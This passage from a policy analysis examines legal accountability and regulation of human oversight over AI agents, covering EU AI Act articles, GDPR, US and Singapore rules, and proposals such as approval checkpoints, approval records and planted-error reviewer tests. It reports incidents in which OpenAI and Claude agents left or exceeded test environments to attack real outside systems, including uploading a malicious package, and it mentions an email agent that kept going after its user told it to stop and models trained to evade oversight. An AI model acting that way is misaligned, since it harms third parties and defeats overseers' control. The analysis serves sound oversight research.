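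OpenAI's own report may also help the state, because one of its headings says that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI had a reason to remove filters that stop a model from hacking, since they would have spoiled a test of hacking ability. That reason does not obviously apply to a monitor that lets agents attack the test target but raises an alarm when they attack anything else.

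OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This argument may help OpenAI if other careful labs took no better precautions. Industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't decisive, because a whole industry can be careless. And if every lab knew that agents might act this way, it is harder to argue that nobody could have expected it.

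The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI learned of the attack. California, citing OpenAI's own claims, says the company became aware only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on July 19, investigated, contacted Hugging Face and made the connection on July 20. The answer matters for judging how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents, but even on OpenAI's account, it found the attack days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

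The METR investigation can't be used to determine whether OpenAI took reasonable care, because OpenAI and the investigators agreed that it would not cover how effective the company's safeguards and response were. It is strong evidence of what the agents did and why, but much weaker evidence of what people at OpenAI should have done.

Other officials have also focused on the company's supervision. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird blamed a badly managed security test, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena over what he called a complete lack of oversight.

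Four nonprofit groups go further in a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists cases in which models "acted without human intervention", including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their models. On this view, a model's autonomy is a reason to hold the company responsible, because the company released or tested something it knew it could not control. The argument is strongest for harms that have already happened in similar tests. It is weaker as a general rule, because a company may know that its models sometimes fail and still take every reasonable precaution in a particular case.

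No court has ruled on these allegations.

### The incidents with Claude

Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between July 30 and September 9, 2026. Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and one of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

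Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. In criminal law, recklessness means that a person was aware of a serious risk and took it without good reason. Calling a model reckless does not identify a person who did that, so a court would ask who configured the tests, whether anyone checked the connection before the tests began, and whether anyone was watching.

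Because of the false instruction, people contributed more to these cases than to the OpenAI case. OpenAI's agents left an environment that was supposed to contain them, whereas Claude was told it could attack freely and had a working connection to real targets. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which may matter for judging the models but has little bearing on whether the people who set up the tests took enough care.

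### "A human makes the final decision"

A strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, shows that a final human decision may explain little of what happened. The strike took place during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. In that war, Palantir's Maven, a military system that uses AI, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

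Accounts of what went wrong differ. Newsweek (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

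These statements can all be true, because software can work as designed and still present old information that leads an officer to approve a target. Amodei's statement describes a general arrangement. If that arrangement held for this strike, a person performed the last act before the attack, but we still wouldn't know what that person saw, whether the warnings reached them, or whether they had time to check.

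A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Ten officers sharing the approvals equally and working without a break would each have had about 14 minutes per target, and a hundred would each have had more than two hours. We can't tell from the speed of the campaign whether the reviews were serious unless we also know how many people approved targets and how long each one spent.

The approval could still matter for an individual's guilt. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, so an officer who honestly believed that the school was a military target would probably not have committed it. But the law of war also requires attackers, including those who plan an attack, to do everything feasible to verify their targets. If the officer relied on an outdated file, investigators would need to establish who was responsible for updating it, who received the warnings, and who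 decided that the system could propose the target without a fresh check.

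## What do regulators already require at these points?

Regulators mostly let companies choose where a person decides. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on approving, interrupting and recording an agent's work, but those rules cover only certain sensitive uses and do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Other laws require a person to be involved in some decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan. A company whose agent pays invoices or writes code has few specific duties at any of the five decision points.

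| Rule | Who has to follow it | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Companies that supply agents for listed purposes, and organisations that use them | Adopted, but not yet applicable | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that make decisions about people using their personal data | In force since 2018 | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
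| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Companies that build or use the technology for important decisions about people | Applies from January 1, 2027 | $20,000 per violation |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Larger businesses, and those that trade heavily in personal data | Existing users must comply by January 1, 2027 | $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if it is intentional or involves a child |
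| Supervision rule of FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms | Brokerage firms | In force | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Any organisation that chooses to follow it | Voluntary | None |

The AI Act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, at the lower of two sums instead of the higher, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the Act's 2026 amendments.

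### The goal determines which rules apply

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's general definitions already cover them, and calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". It doesn't advise on where to put a checkpoint. It notes that transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content.

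The stricter duties depend on whether an agent is "high-risk", which in turn depends on its purpose. An agent is high-risk if it serves one of the purposes in eight listed areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment. Nannini and colleagues sorted common types of agent by these criteria:

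| What the agent does | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Screens and ranks job applicants | Yes |
| Suggests diagnoses | Yes, if its purpose makes it a medical device |
| Processes invoices and keeps accounts | Only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness |
| Monitors and repairs computer systems | Only if it helps run critical infrastructure |
| Answers customers | Only if it feeds into decisions such as credit or insurance |
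| Writes code, or manages someone's email and calendar | Usually not |

The invoice agent therefore escapes the high-risk rules, however large the payments, and so do most coding agents.

Many agents have no single purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 under which the Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. The provider is the company that supplies the system under its own name, whether or not it developed the model. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's other materials showed that high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable.

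A customer can also change an agent's legal status by giving it a new goal. A company that sets a general office agent to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. Since the 2026 amendments, the original provider has had to help by sharing technical documents and known weaknesses, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

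Keeping a human decision can help exempt a system from the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Under Article 6(3), a system used in a listed area is not high-risk if it only performs a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome. An agent that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify for this exemption, but one that ranks applicants would not, because the Act always treats systems that profile people in these areas as high-risk.

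The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to delay them. It attributes difficulties in applying them partly to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed areas, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

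Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules will cover a stand-alone system on the market before the December date only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. So if a hiring agent reached the market in November 2027 and nobody substantially modified it, a private employer could keep using it without the new safeguards.

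It may be hard to say when such a change has happened to an agent, because an agent that builds up memories can start to behave differently without anyone installing an update. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to misuse them. Nannini and colleagues derive from this a duty to restrict an agent's permissions, although the Act has no article on permissions. They argue that the provider must enforce the limits in the software around the model, not through written instructions. For example, an agent that summarizes email should have a connection that can read messages but not send or delete them.

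They also argue that an agent should never have more power than the person giving it the task. This limit would have stopped the insider in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, who used an agent's broad rights to delete firewall logs.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, covers permissions more directly. It advises organisations to decide which tasks suit an agent, give the agent only the tools and data it needs, and make sure they can take the agent offline. The advice is voluntary, but the framework states that organisations remain accountable for what their agents do.

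Under a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, a broker with direct access to a stock exchange must automatically block orders that exceed credit or capital limits the broker has set in advance. The rule applies whether a person, a conventional program or an AI agent produces the order.

Knight Capital's trading failure shows why the SEC requires a limit on orders rather than approval of each one. In August 2012, faulty software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, about 1,500 per second, and the firm lost over $460 million. No person could have approved each order at that speed. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013 because its controls had not met the rule.

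In its annual oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to restrict an agent's behaviour and how to track its actions. These suggestions are not binding, but FINRA's Rule 3110 requires firms to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to make them comply with the law, whatever technology they use.

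### What overseers must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the AI Act's main rule on approval and interruption. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. They can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

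The fourth paragraph lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. Suppose an agent ranks 500 job applicants and emails rejections to 450 of them:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example with the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it often misreads foreign qualifications, and notice if rejections suddenly rise |
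| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a precise-looking score may be wrong |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score measures skill or similarity to people hired before |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview an applicant whom the agent ranked last |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stop the rejection emails and keep a list of who has received one |

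None of these clauses requires the agent to wait for approval. They apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider might conclude that a human on the loop is enough. Nannini and colleagues think this depends on the provider's risk assessment. If an action is irreversible and would leave an unacceptable risk, reviewing it afterwards is not enough, and the provider would need something like a confirmation prompt, a way to undo the action, or limits that the deployer can adjust.

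**Awareness of automation bias.** The duty in clause (b) is unlikely to achieve much by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A warning does not help a reviewer who has two seconds per case. Knowing about the risks also did not seem to make the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey more careful.

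**The power to stop.** Gardhouse and colleagues call it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and then halt or reverse it. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it, and reversing an action requires a safe state to return to. If the hiring agent has sent 300 of 450 rejections, stopping it prevents only the remaining 150.

The clause could still rule out badly designed controls. A high-risk agent that kept going after its user told it to stop, like the email agent Yan described, would not comply. Nannini and colleagues add that training can teach a model to evade oversight even when it is instructed not to, so the stop control has to work whatever the model does.

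Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a fixed checkpoint in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera footage, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider this requirement disproportionate.

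Two reviewers can still miss most problems. In Anthropic's experiment, individual testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Two reviewers who each refused that share independently would stop about 25%. Two people seeing the same misleading screen would probably do worse, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Comparing faces is a different task, so these figures do not predict how well the EU rule will work. They do show that the number of approvals matters less than how likely each reviewer is to notice a problem.

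### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisations have reason to think that using a system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

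An employee like the clerk in the invoice example may not have enough "authority" if they can refuse a single action but need a manager's permission to stop the agent. "Support" could include time to review, although the Act sets no limit on how many cases one person may handle. In IAPP's view, an organisation chart does not prove oversight. A deployer should be able to show who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers their intervention and whom they turn to next.

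Providers must design and explain oversight measures, but Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between the two articles because they think Article 26 does not clearly oblige deployers to implement those measures. The text also supports a stricter reading. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and the article leaves them free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which implies that they will implement the measures. Until a court or regulator settles the point, a cautious deployer would follow the stricter reading.

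Banks and other regulated financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules that already apply to them, so the Act may change little about how they monitor an agent.

Article 4 already requires deployers of every kind of agent, including the one that pays invoices, to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Until July 2026, they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The duty is now easier to meet because a company can comply by providing suitable training, without having to bring staff to a particular level of knowledge.

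### When does a person's involvement count?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job applicant or refusing a loan can have such effects, but paying a supplier's invoice normally does not. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can afterwards demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

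The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a human approver. European data protection authorities therefore set a minimum standard in 2018 guidelines. Human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

Courts have also looked beyond whether a person formally approved a decision. In 2023, Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that employees had reviewed its decisions to remove drivers from its app for suspected fraud. The court found too little evidence of real human intervention, partly because Uber had not explained those employees' qualifications and knowledge. Later that year, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A human approval at the end may therefore come too late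 if an earlier automated step effectively decided the outcome.

Suppose a recruiter receives the hiring agent's list of 450 proposed rejections and approves them all in 15 minutes. That is two seconds per applicant, so the recruiter cannot have considered the relevant information about each one. Under the 2018 guidelines, the rejections would probably count as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked "approve" before any email went out.

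California's privacy regulator reaches a similar result with a more precise definition. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
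- have the authority to make or change the decision

The recruiter might satisfy the first and last conditions but not the one on analysis. The company would then have to notify applicants in advance and explain on request how it used the technology. It would also have to let them opt out unless an exception applies, such as the one for companies that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

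Colorado relies mainly on review after the decision. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with a narrower one. Under the new law, companies must tell people when they use technology that materially influences an important decision, and must explain any unfavourable outcome. The person can then ask for human review, which the company must provide as far as is commercially reasonable.

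Review after the decision reaches only people who ask for it. If one in 30 rejected applicants asked, a person would review 15 of the 450 cases. That could give the reviewer enough time to examine each case properly, but a mistake affecting the other 435 might go unnoticed.

These laws test whether a reviewer had the knowledge, information and power to disagree. None of them sets a minimum for how many mistakes the reviewer must catch, which would be harder to prove. Singapore's voluntary framework goes a little further by recommending human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and advising organisations to check regularly whether their human oversight works.

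### What the records have to show

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its daily operation. *Article 19*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers.

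These articles do not generally require a log to record who approved an action. Article 12 mentions people only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. The hiring agent's log could therefore show that the system sent 450 rejections at 4:15 p.m. without showing who approved them or what that person saw.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs do not meet the Act's requirements when people and AI share high-risk work. Typical logs record inputs, outputs, times and tool calls, but many serious failures come from unclear roles or from the way people delegate and supervise. This argument fits the Act's aim of traceability. But lawmakers required names in only one case, so a provider could reply that the omission in the others was deliberate.

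Technical standards could settle the question. Regulators presume that a provider meets the corresponding part of the Act if it follows a European standard that the EU has officially cited. Nannini and colleagues described the January 2026 draft of one standard, prEN 18229-1, as covering logging, transparency and human oversight together. The standards bodies have since split up that draft, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went out for comment in May, covers only logging. Its table of contents lists "natural persons involved in review" only under remote biometric identification, so the new draft does not appear to settle the question.

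A separate draft standard, prEN 18229-3, now covers human oversight. Its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for comment until October 7, 2026. In June, Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither the European logging draft nor its international counterpart was final. Providers designing agents for 2027 have therefore had to work largely from the Act's general wording.

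The six-month minimum may also be too short. If the hiring agent wrongly rejects someone in January and the person learns of a pattern of discrimination in August, the logs may already have been deleted. The Act requires a period suited to the system's purpose, which could be longer, but companies may have to delete personal information sooner under data protection law. California's employment rules avoid this uncertainty by requiring employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years.

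US securities rules come closer to requiring a record of who was responsible. A broker's record of a customer's order must identify the employee responsible for the account, if there is one, and anyone else who entered or accepted the order for the customer. Firms must keep these records for at least three years. The rule predates AI agents and does not require firms to record what an approver saw on the screen.

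Orrick notes that the EU's AI Office now has sole authority over AI systems when the same company develops both the system and its underlying model. This would include a coding agent that runs on its maker's own model. One regulator could then ask that company about both the model and the agent, though the customer may still hold the approval records.

### Where no rule applies

The table below leaves out the voluntary advice from Singapore and FINRA, and general duties such as staff training.

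| Decision point | Specific binding rules | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Sensitive purposes bring an agent under the EU's high-risk rules from December 2027 | Most office work and programming |
| Permissions | High-risk agents must resist misuse. US brokers must block orders above set limits | Other agents' access to files, accounts and money |
| Approval | Two people must confirm a remote biometric match. Some decisions about individuals need meaningful human involvement or a later review | Payments, deletions and changes to software |
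| Interruption | High-risk agents need a working stop control and a competent overseer | All other agents |
| Acceptance | Overseers must be able to reject or reverse a high-risk agent's output | Code, accounts and reports that people accept just by using them |
| Records of these decisions | High-risk agents must keep logs, but only biometric systems must name the reviewers | Who approved an action, and what they saw |

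All of these gaps apply to military agents in the EU, because the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The largest gap in these requirements is criminal use. The GTG-1002 operators were already breaking computer intrusion laws that carry prison sentences, so they would not have appointed a trained overseer or kept their logs for six months to comply with a regulation. A better approval screen would only have helped them run the attack.

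The AI Act can affect such operations only indirectly, through the companies whose models they use. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice that helps them comply lists cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks they must examine. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. They also find that the code contains little concrete guidance on controlling agents and does not discuss model-level emergency stops.

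The AI Office can now fine developers that break the underlying rules, and can add payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a violation continues. These penalties give developers a strong reason to look for misuse on their own services. Developers cannot monitor a model that a criminal has downloaded, and no rule in the table gives anyone else a way to do so.

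## Which further requirements would work?

For companies that use agents lawfully, the evidence best supports three requirements: a person's approval before large or irreversible actions, a record of what that person saw, and regular tests of whether reviewers notice harmful requests. None of these would stop criminals. Regulators can reach them and hostile states only through the companies that supply their models and computing power, and through the evidence those companies hold.

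### Whom can a regulator compel?

A regulator can order a bank to keep a checkpoint in its payment agent, because the bank has a licence and money to lose. The table lists six possible requirements, whom a regulator could compel to follow each one, and what each would reveal if something went wrong.

| Requirement | Whom a regulator can compel | What an investigator would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of irreversible or high-value actions | Deployers and companies that supply agents | Who let the action go ahead, and when |
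| Approval of a plan instead of each step | Deployers and suppliers | What the person agreed to, and where the agent departed from it |
| Detailed approval records | Deployers and suppliers | What the approver knew |
| Tests with planted errors | Deployers, and suppliers that serve many of them | How likely reviewers were to notice such a mistake |
| Agent identifiers | Deployers, suppliers, and the websites and networks that agents use | Which organisation to contact |
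| User verification and misuse reports | Model developers and resellers | Who opened the account and what they asked for |

Criminals would ignore the first five requirements. The last could affect them because it binds the developer, whatever the customer intends. A foreign regulator also cannot enforce fines against an intelligence service, but a government can ask a developer to close the service's accounts, obtain server records from a hosting company, and use the evidence to publicly accuse the state responsible.

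### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to use.

Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy fraud-detection software that critics call inaccurate. The agency promises that an official will check every accusation. This satisfies the critics, so nobody fixes the software, and the officials have too little time to do more than approve its output. When a false accusation comes to light, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved it.

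Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Human review can prevent mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a system that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud. Without human involvement, 93% of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person reviewed them. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but review probably spared many innocent people.

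The same figures also support Green's argument. An agency that is wrong in 44% of its accusations still has a broken system. Yet when Michigan settled a lawsuit over the false accusations, it agreed to involve a person in every fraud decision, which could make the system look repaired.

Another reply is that reviewers need more time and better information. Hossain and colleagues' experiment partly supports this, since the best screen more than halved the share of harmful requests that volunteers approved. Time may be harder to provide. Green was still warning in 2025 that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*).

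Green's public review would not suit most private companies, which change their software often and do not answer to voters. His demand for evidence is easier to apply to them. A regulator could refuse to count human approval as a safeguard until a company has tested whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

### What is the person there to do?

Nobody can test a reviewer without knowing what the reviewer is for. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without deciding that person's purpose. They say these lawmakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap" of assuming that a combined system will have the strengths of both people and machines. The name comes from an old way of dividing work into what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at".

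Giving people more control may not make an operation safer. In 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was in a collision that killed ten sailors. The captain had put the ship's new navigation system in manual mode because it had been unreliable. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let sailors at different stations transfer the steering to each other without noticing. The added control made the ship more dangerous because the designers had not made it clear who was steering.

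Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop may have. The last column below adds a way for a regulator to check whether someone is filling each role.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catch errors and bias, and allow for unusual circumstances | How many planted errors they catch |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Whether the stop control works and someone is on duty |
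| Justification | Give reasons for a decision | Whether the reasons match the evidence |
| Dignity | Ensure that a person, not only a machine, decides about someone | Whether that someone could put their case |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Whether they had the power, time and information to refuse |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | None that concerns performance |
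| Friction | Slow the system down | How long actions wait |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Whether the job still exists |
| Interface | Connect users to the system | Whether users can reach them |

A rule that says only "a human must approve" could serve any of these roles. A clerk who approves every payment without reading it still provides friction. If an attacker takes over the payment agent on Friday evening, no large payment will go out until the clerk returns on Monday. But the clerk doesn't correct any mistakes, and it would be unfair to hold them accountable if they had no time to read.

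The phrase "human in the loop" is just as vague about how much the person takes part. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) separates three arrangements with concepts from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute:

- In a **total function**, the system always produces a result by itself. The human monitoring is trivial.
- In a **many-one reduction**, the system turns its task into one question, and the person's answer settles the result. Approval at the very end works like this.
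- In a **Turing reduction**, the system can consult the person repeatedly and use each answer in its next steps, like an agent that asks questions as it works.

The paper finds that these arrangements differ greatly in safety and legal status, and that UK and EU law focuses on some that may not achieve what lawmakers want. It also warns against scapegoating a person who could not have prevented the failure.

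People often have several roles, as Crootof and colleagues acknowledge, so if a law names only one, a company might do the minimum for that role and neglect the others. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by naming every role they rely on and attaching a check to each. A bank clerk might need to catch errors and answer for the result, while an engineer on night duty might only need to be able to stop the agent.

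### Approval before irreversible or large actions

Human approval takes little time if few actions require it. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would need approval for about eight of them if only irreversible calls required it. Volunteers using Hossain and colleagues' best screen took about 33 seconds per decision. At that speed, approving eight calls would take less than five minutes, while approving all 1,000 would take more than nine hours.

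Whether a check is worth its cost also depends on the reviewer. In purely financial terms, it is worthwhile if

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of the check, *p* the probability that the action is harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches and *L* the loss. This is Learned Hand's formula with *d* added, because a reviewer may miss the problem.

In the invoice example, a check costs €3 and one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. The expected loss on a €15,000 payment is €15, so checking it pays off only if the clerk catches more than one fraud in five. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and a clerk who caught frauds at that rate would cost more than they saved. But the formula counts only the company's money. If other people bear part of the loss, a regulator has reason to require checks the company would skip.

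The requirement fails if a company defines "irreversible" too narrowly, lets people give standing approvals, or leaves the agent another way to take the same action. It also fails if someone can split a large payment into several small ones. An inspector can find most of these problems by examining the software's settings and testing them.

### Should the law fix any checkpoints?

Anthropic advises lawmakers not to prescribe specific forms of human involvement yet. It argues that a duty to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that policy should instead focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. Anthropic bases this advice on how experienced users shift from approving actions to interrupting the agent.

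Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, but the experiments support its objection to requiring human approval for every action. The alternative it proposes has less support, particularly for harm that is hard to notice or irreversible.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus takes a middle position. It calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Under this approach, autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default", so the organisation can require fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable.

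Reliability is easier to prove for small, frequent actions than for large, rare ones. If an agent has taken *n* similar actions without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After a year of 2,256 small payments without a fraud, the rate is probably below 0.13%. After 144 large payments without a fraud, the rate could still be 2.1%, or three frauds a year at €15,000 each. A clean record is also weak evidence about how a new version of the model would perform or how the agent would handle a new kind of attack.

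This is an argument for fixed checkpoints before large actions. They are also easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a €15,000 payment waited for approval, but would struggle to judge whether someone was "in a position" to intervene. A fixed rule also protects employees whose manager wants them to switch the checkpoint off.

Scaling rules to risk can be hard. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively place nearly 40% in the EU AI Act's risk categories. A rule about payments above a certain sum, or about the deletion of live records, leaves less room for disagreement about when it applies.

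Fixed rules will become outdated as agents change, and some will cover actions that turn out to be harmless. Lawmakers could limit both problems by requiring checkpoints only for a short list of large or irreversible actions and reviewing the list regularly. For everything else, companies could choose their own arrangement if they can show that it works.

### Approving a plan

Approving a plan lets a person see how an agent's steps fit together, which approving each step separately does not. Claude Code users also reject plans far more often than single actions, though that doesn't show that they notice more of the harmful ones.

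Reading one plan usually takes less time than answering dozens of prompts. But an agent may depart from the plan, or the plan may be so vague that it permits almost anything. For example, a user who approves "clean up old customer records" has not chosen which records to delete.

The harness can reduce this risk by limiting the agent to the actions in the approved plan. Suppose the plan is to delete 40 records that are more than seven years old from one archive. The harness then permits deletions only in that archive, checks each record's age, and stops the agent before a 41st deletion. A regulator that lets plan approval replace individual prompts should require such limits, because otherwise nothing stops the agent from doing something the person didn't approve.

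### Records of what the approver saw

A useful approval record identifies the person and includes the exact action, the time, the answer and a copy of the screen. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives an example of a log for an agent that writes emails. The log records who must approve the email, what kind of answer the agent needs, when the agent must ask and how it contacts the person. It also records an instruction to change the date of an event. But the published entries do not include the draft that the person read, so an investigator could not use them to tell what the person approved. The example does not test whether such logs improve oversight.

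Storing records is cheap, but it can seriously compromise privacy. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed this problem. Investigators need detailed logs to trace a medical agent's mistake, but those logs may contain intimate facts about patients. The paper suggests keeping separate layers of records, restricting who can open them, and storing evidence for regulators under different rules from routine data.

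A company can also keep the only copy of a record and still prove that it has not altered it. Its software calculates a hash, a short code derived from the record, and sends only the hash to an outside organisation. If someone later changes the record, it will no longer produce the same hash.

An approval record is misleading if several employees share a login, and it cannot prove that the approver read the screen. It would be fairer to approvers if it included how many other requests they had answered that day, because an investigator could then see whether careful review was possible. No experiment has shown that better records prevent harm. The argument for requiring them is that courts and investigators often cannot establish what an approval meant without them.

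### Planting errors to test reviewers

A company can test reviewers by occasionally adding a harmful request that the software will not carry out. Airports already test screeners in a similar way. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screeners report them.

Such tests provide the evidence that Green demands. They may also make reviewers more alert. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If planted errors mean that reviewers see harmful requests more often, they may catch more of the real ones.

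A small company can't learn much from its own tests. If it plants one error a month and the clerk catches 6 of the 12 in a year, the true detection rate could be anywhere between about 21% and 79%. A supplier with 100 such customers could combine 1,200 results and, if half were caught, narrow the range to between about 47% and 53%. A regulator should therefore put the duty on suppliers as well as deployers.

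Companies could make the tests meaningless by choosing obvious errors, so someone independent should choose the errors. Companies could also use the results to punish individual clerks instead of fixing a bad screen or an impossible workload. The software must reliably block planted actions, because a test payment that goes through loses real money.

### Identifiers that link an agent to its deployer

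An identifier could have shortened Hugging Face's search for the source of the attack by OpenAI's agents. Each agent would send a number with its requests, along with a digital signature that other agents could not forge. The website could report the number to a registry without having to see the deployer's name. The registry would then contact the deployer or disclose its identity to an investigator.

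The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models mentions methods of identifying systems as a possible safeguard but, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, does not require them. Companies would have to agree on a common format, pay for the registry and replace stolen keys. An agent that used the same number everywhere would also reduce its owner's privacy, because websites could combine their records to follow the owner's activities.

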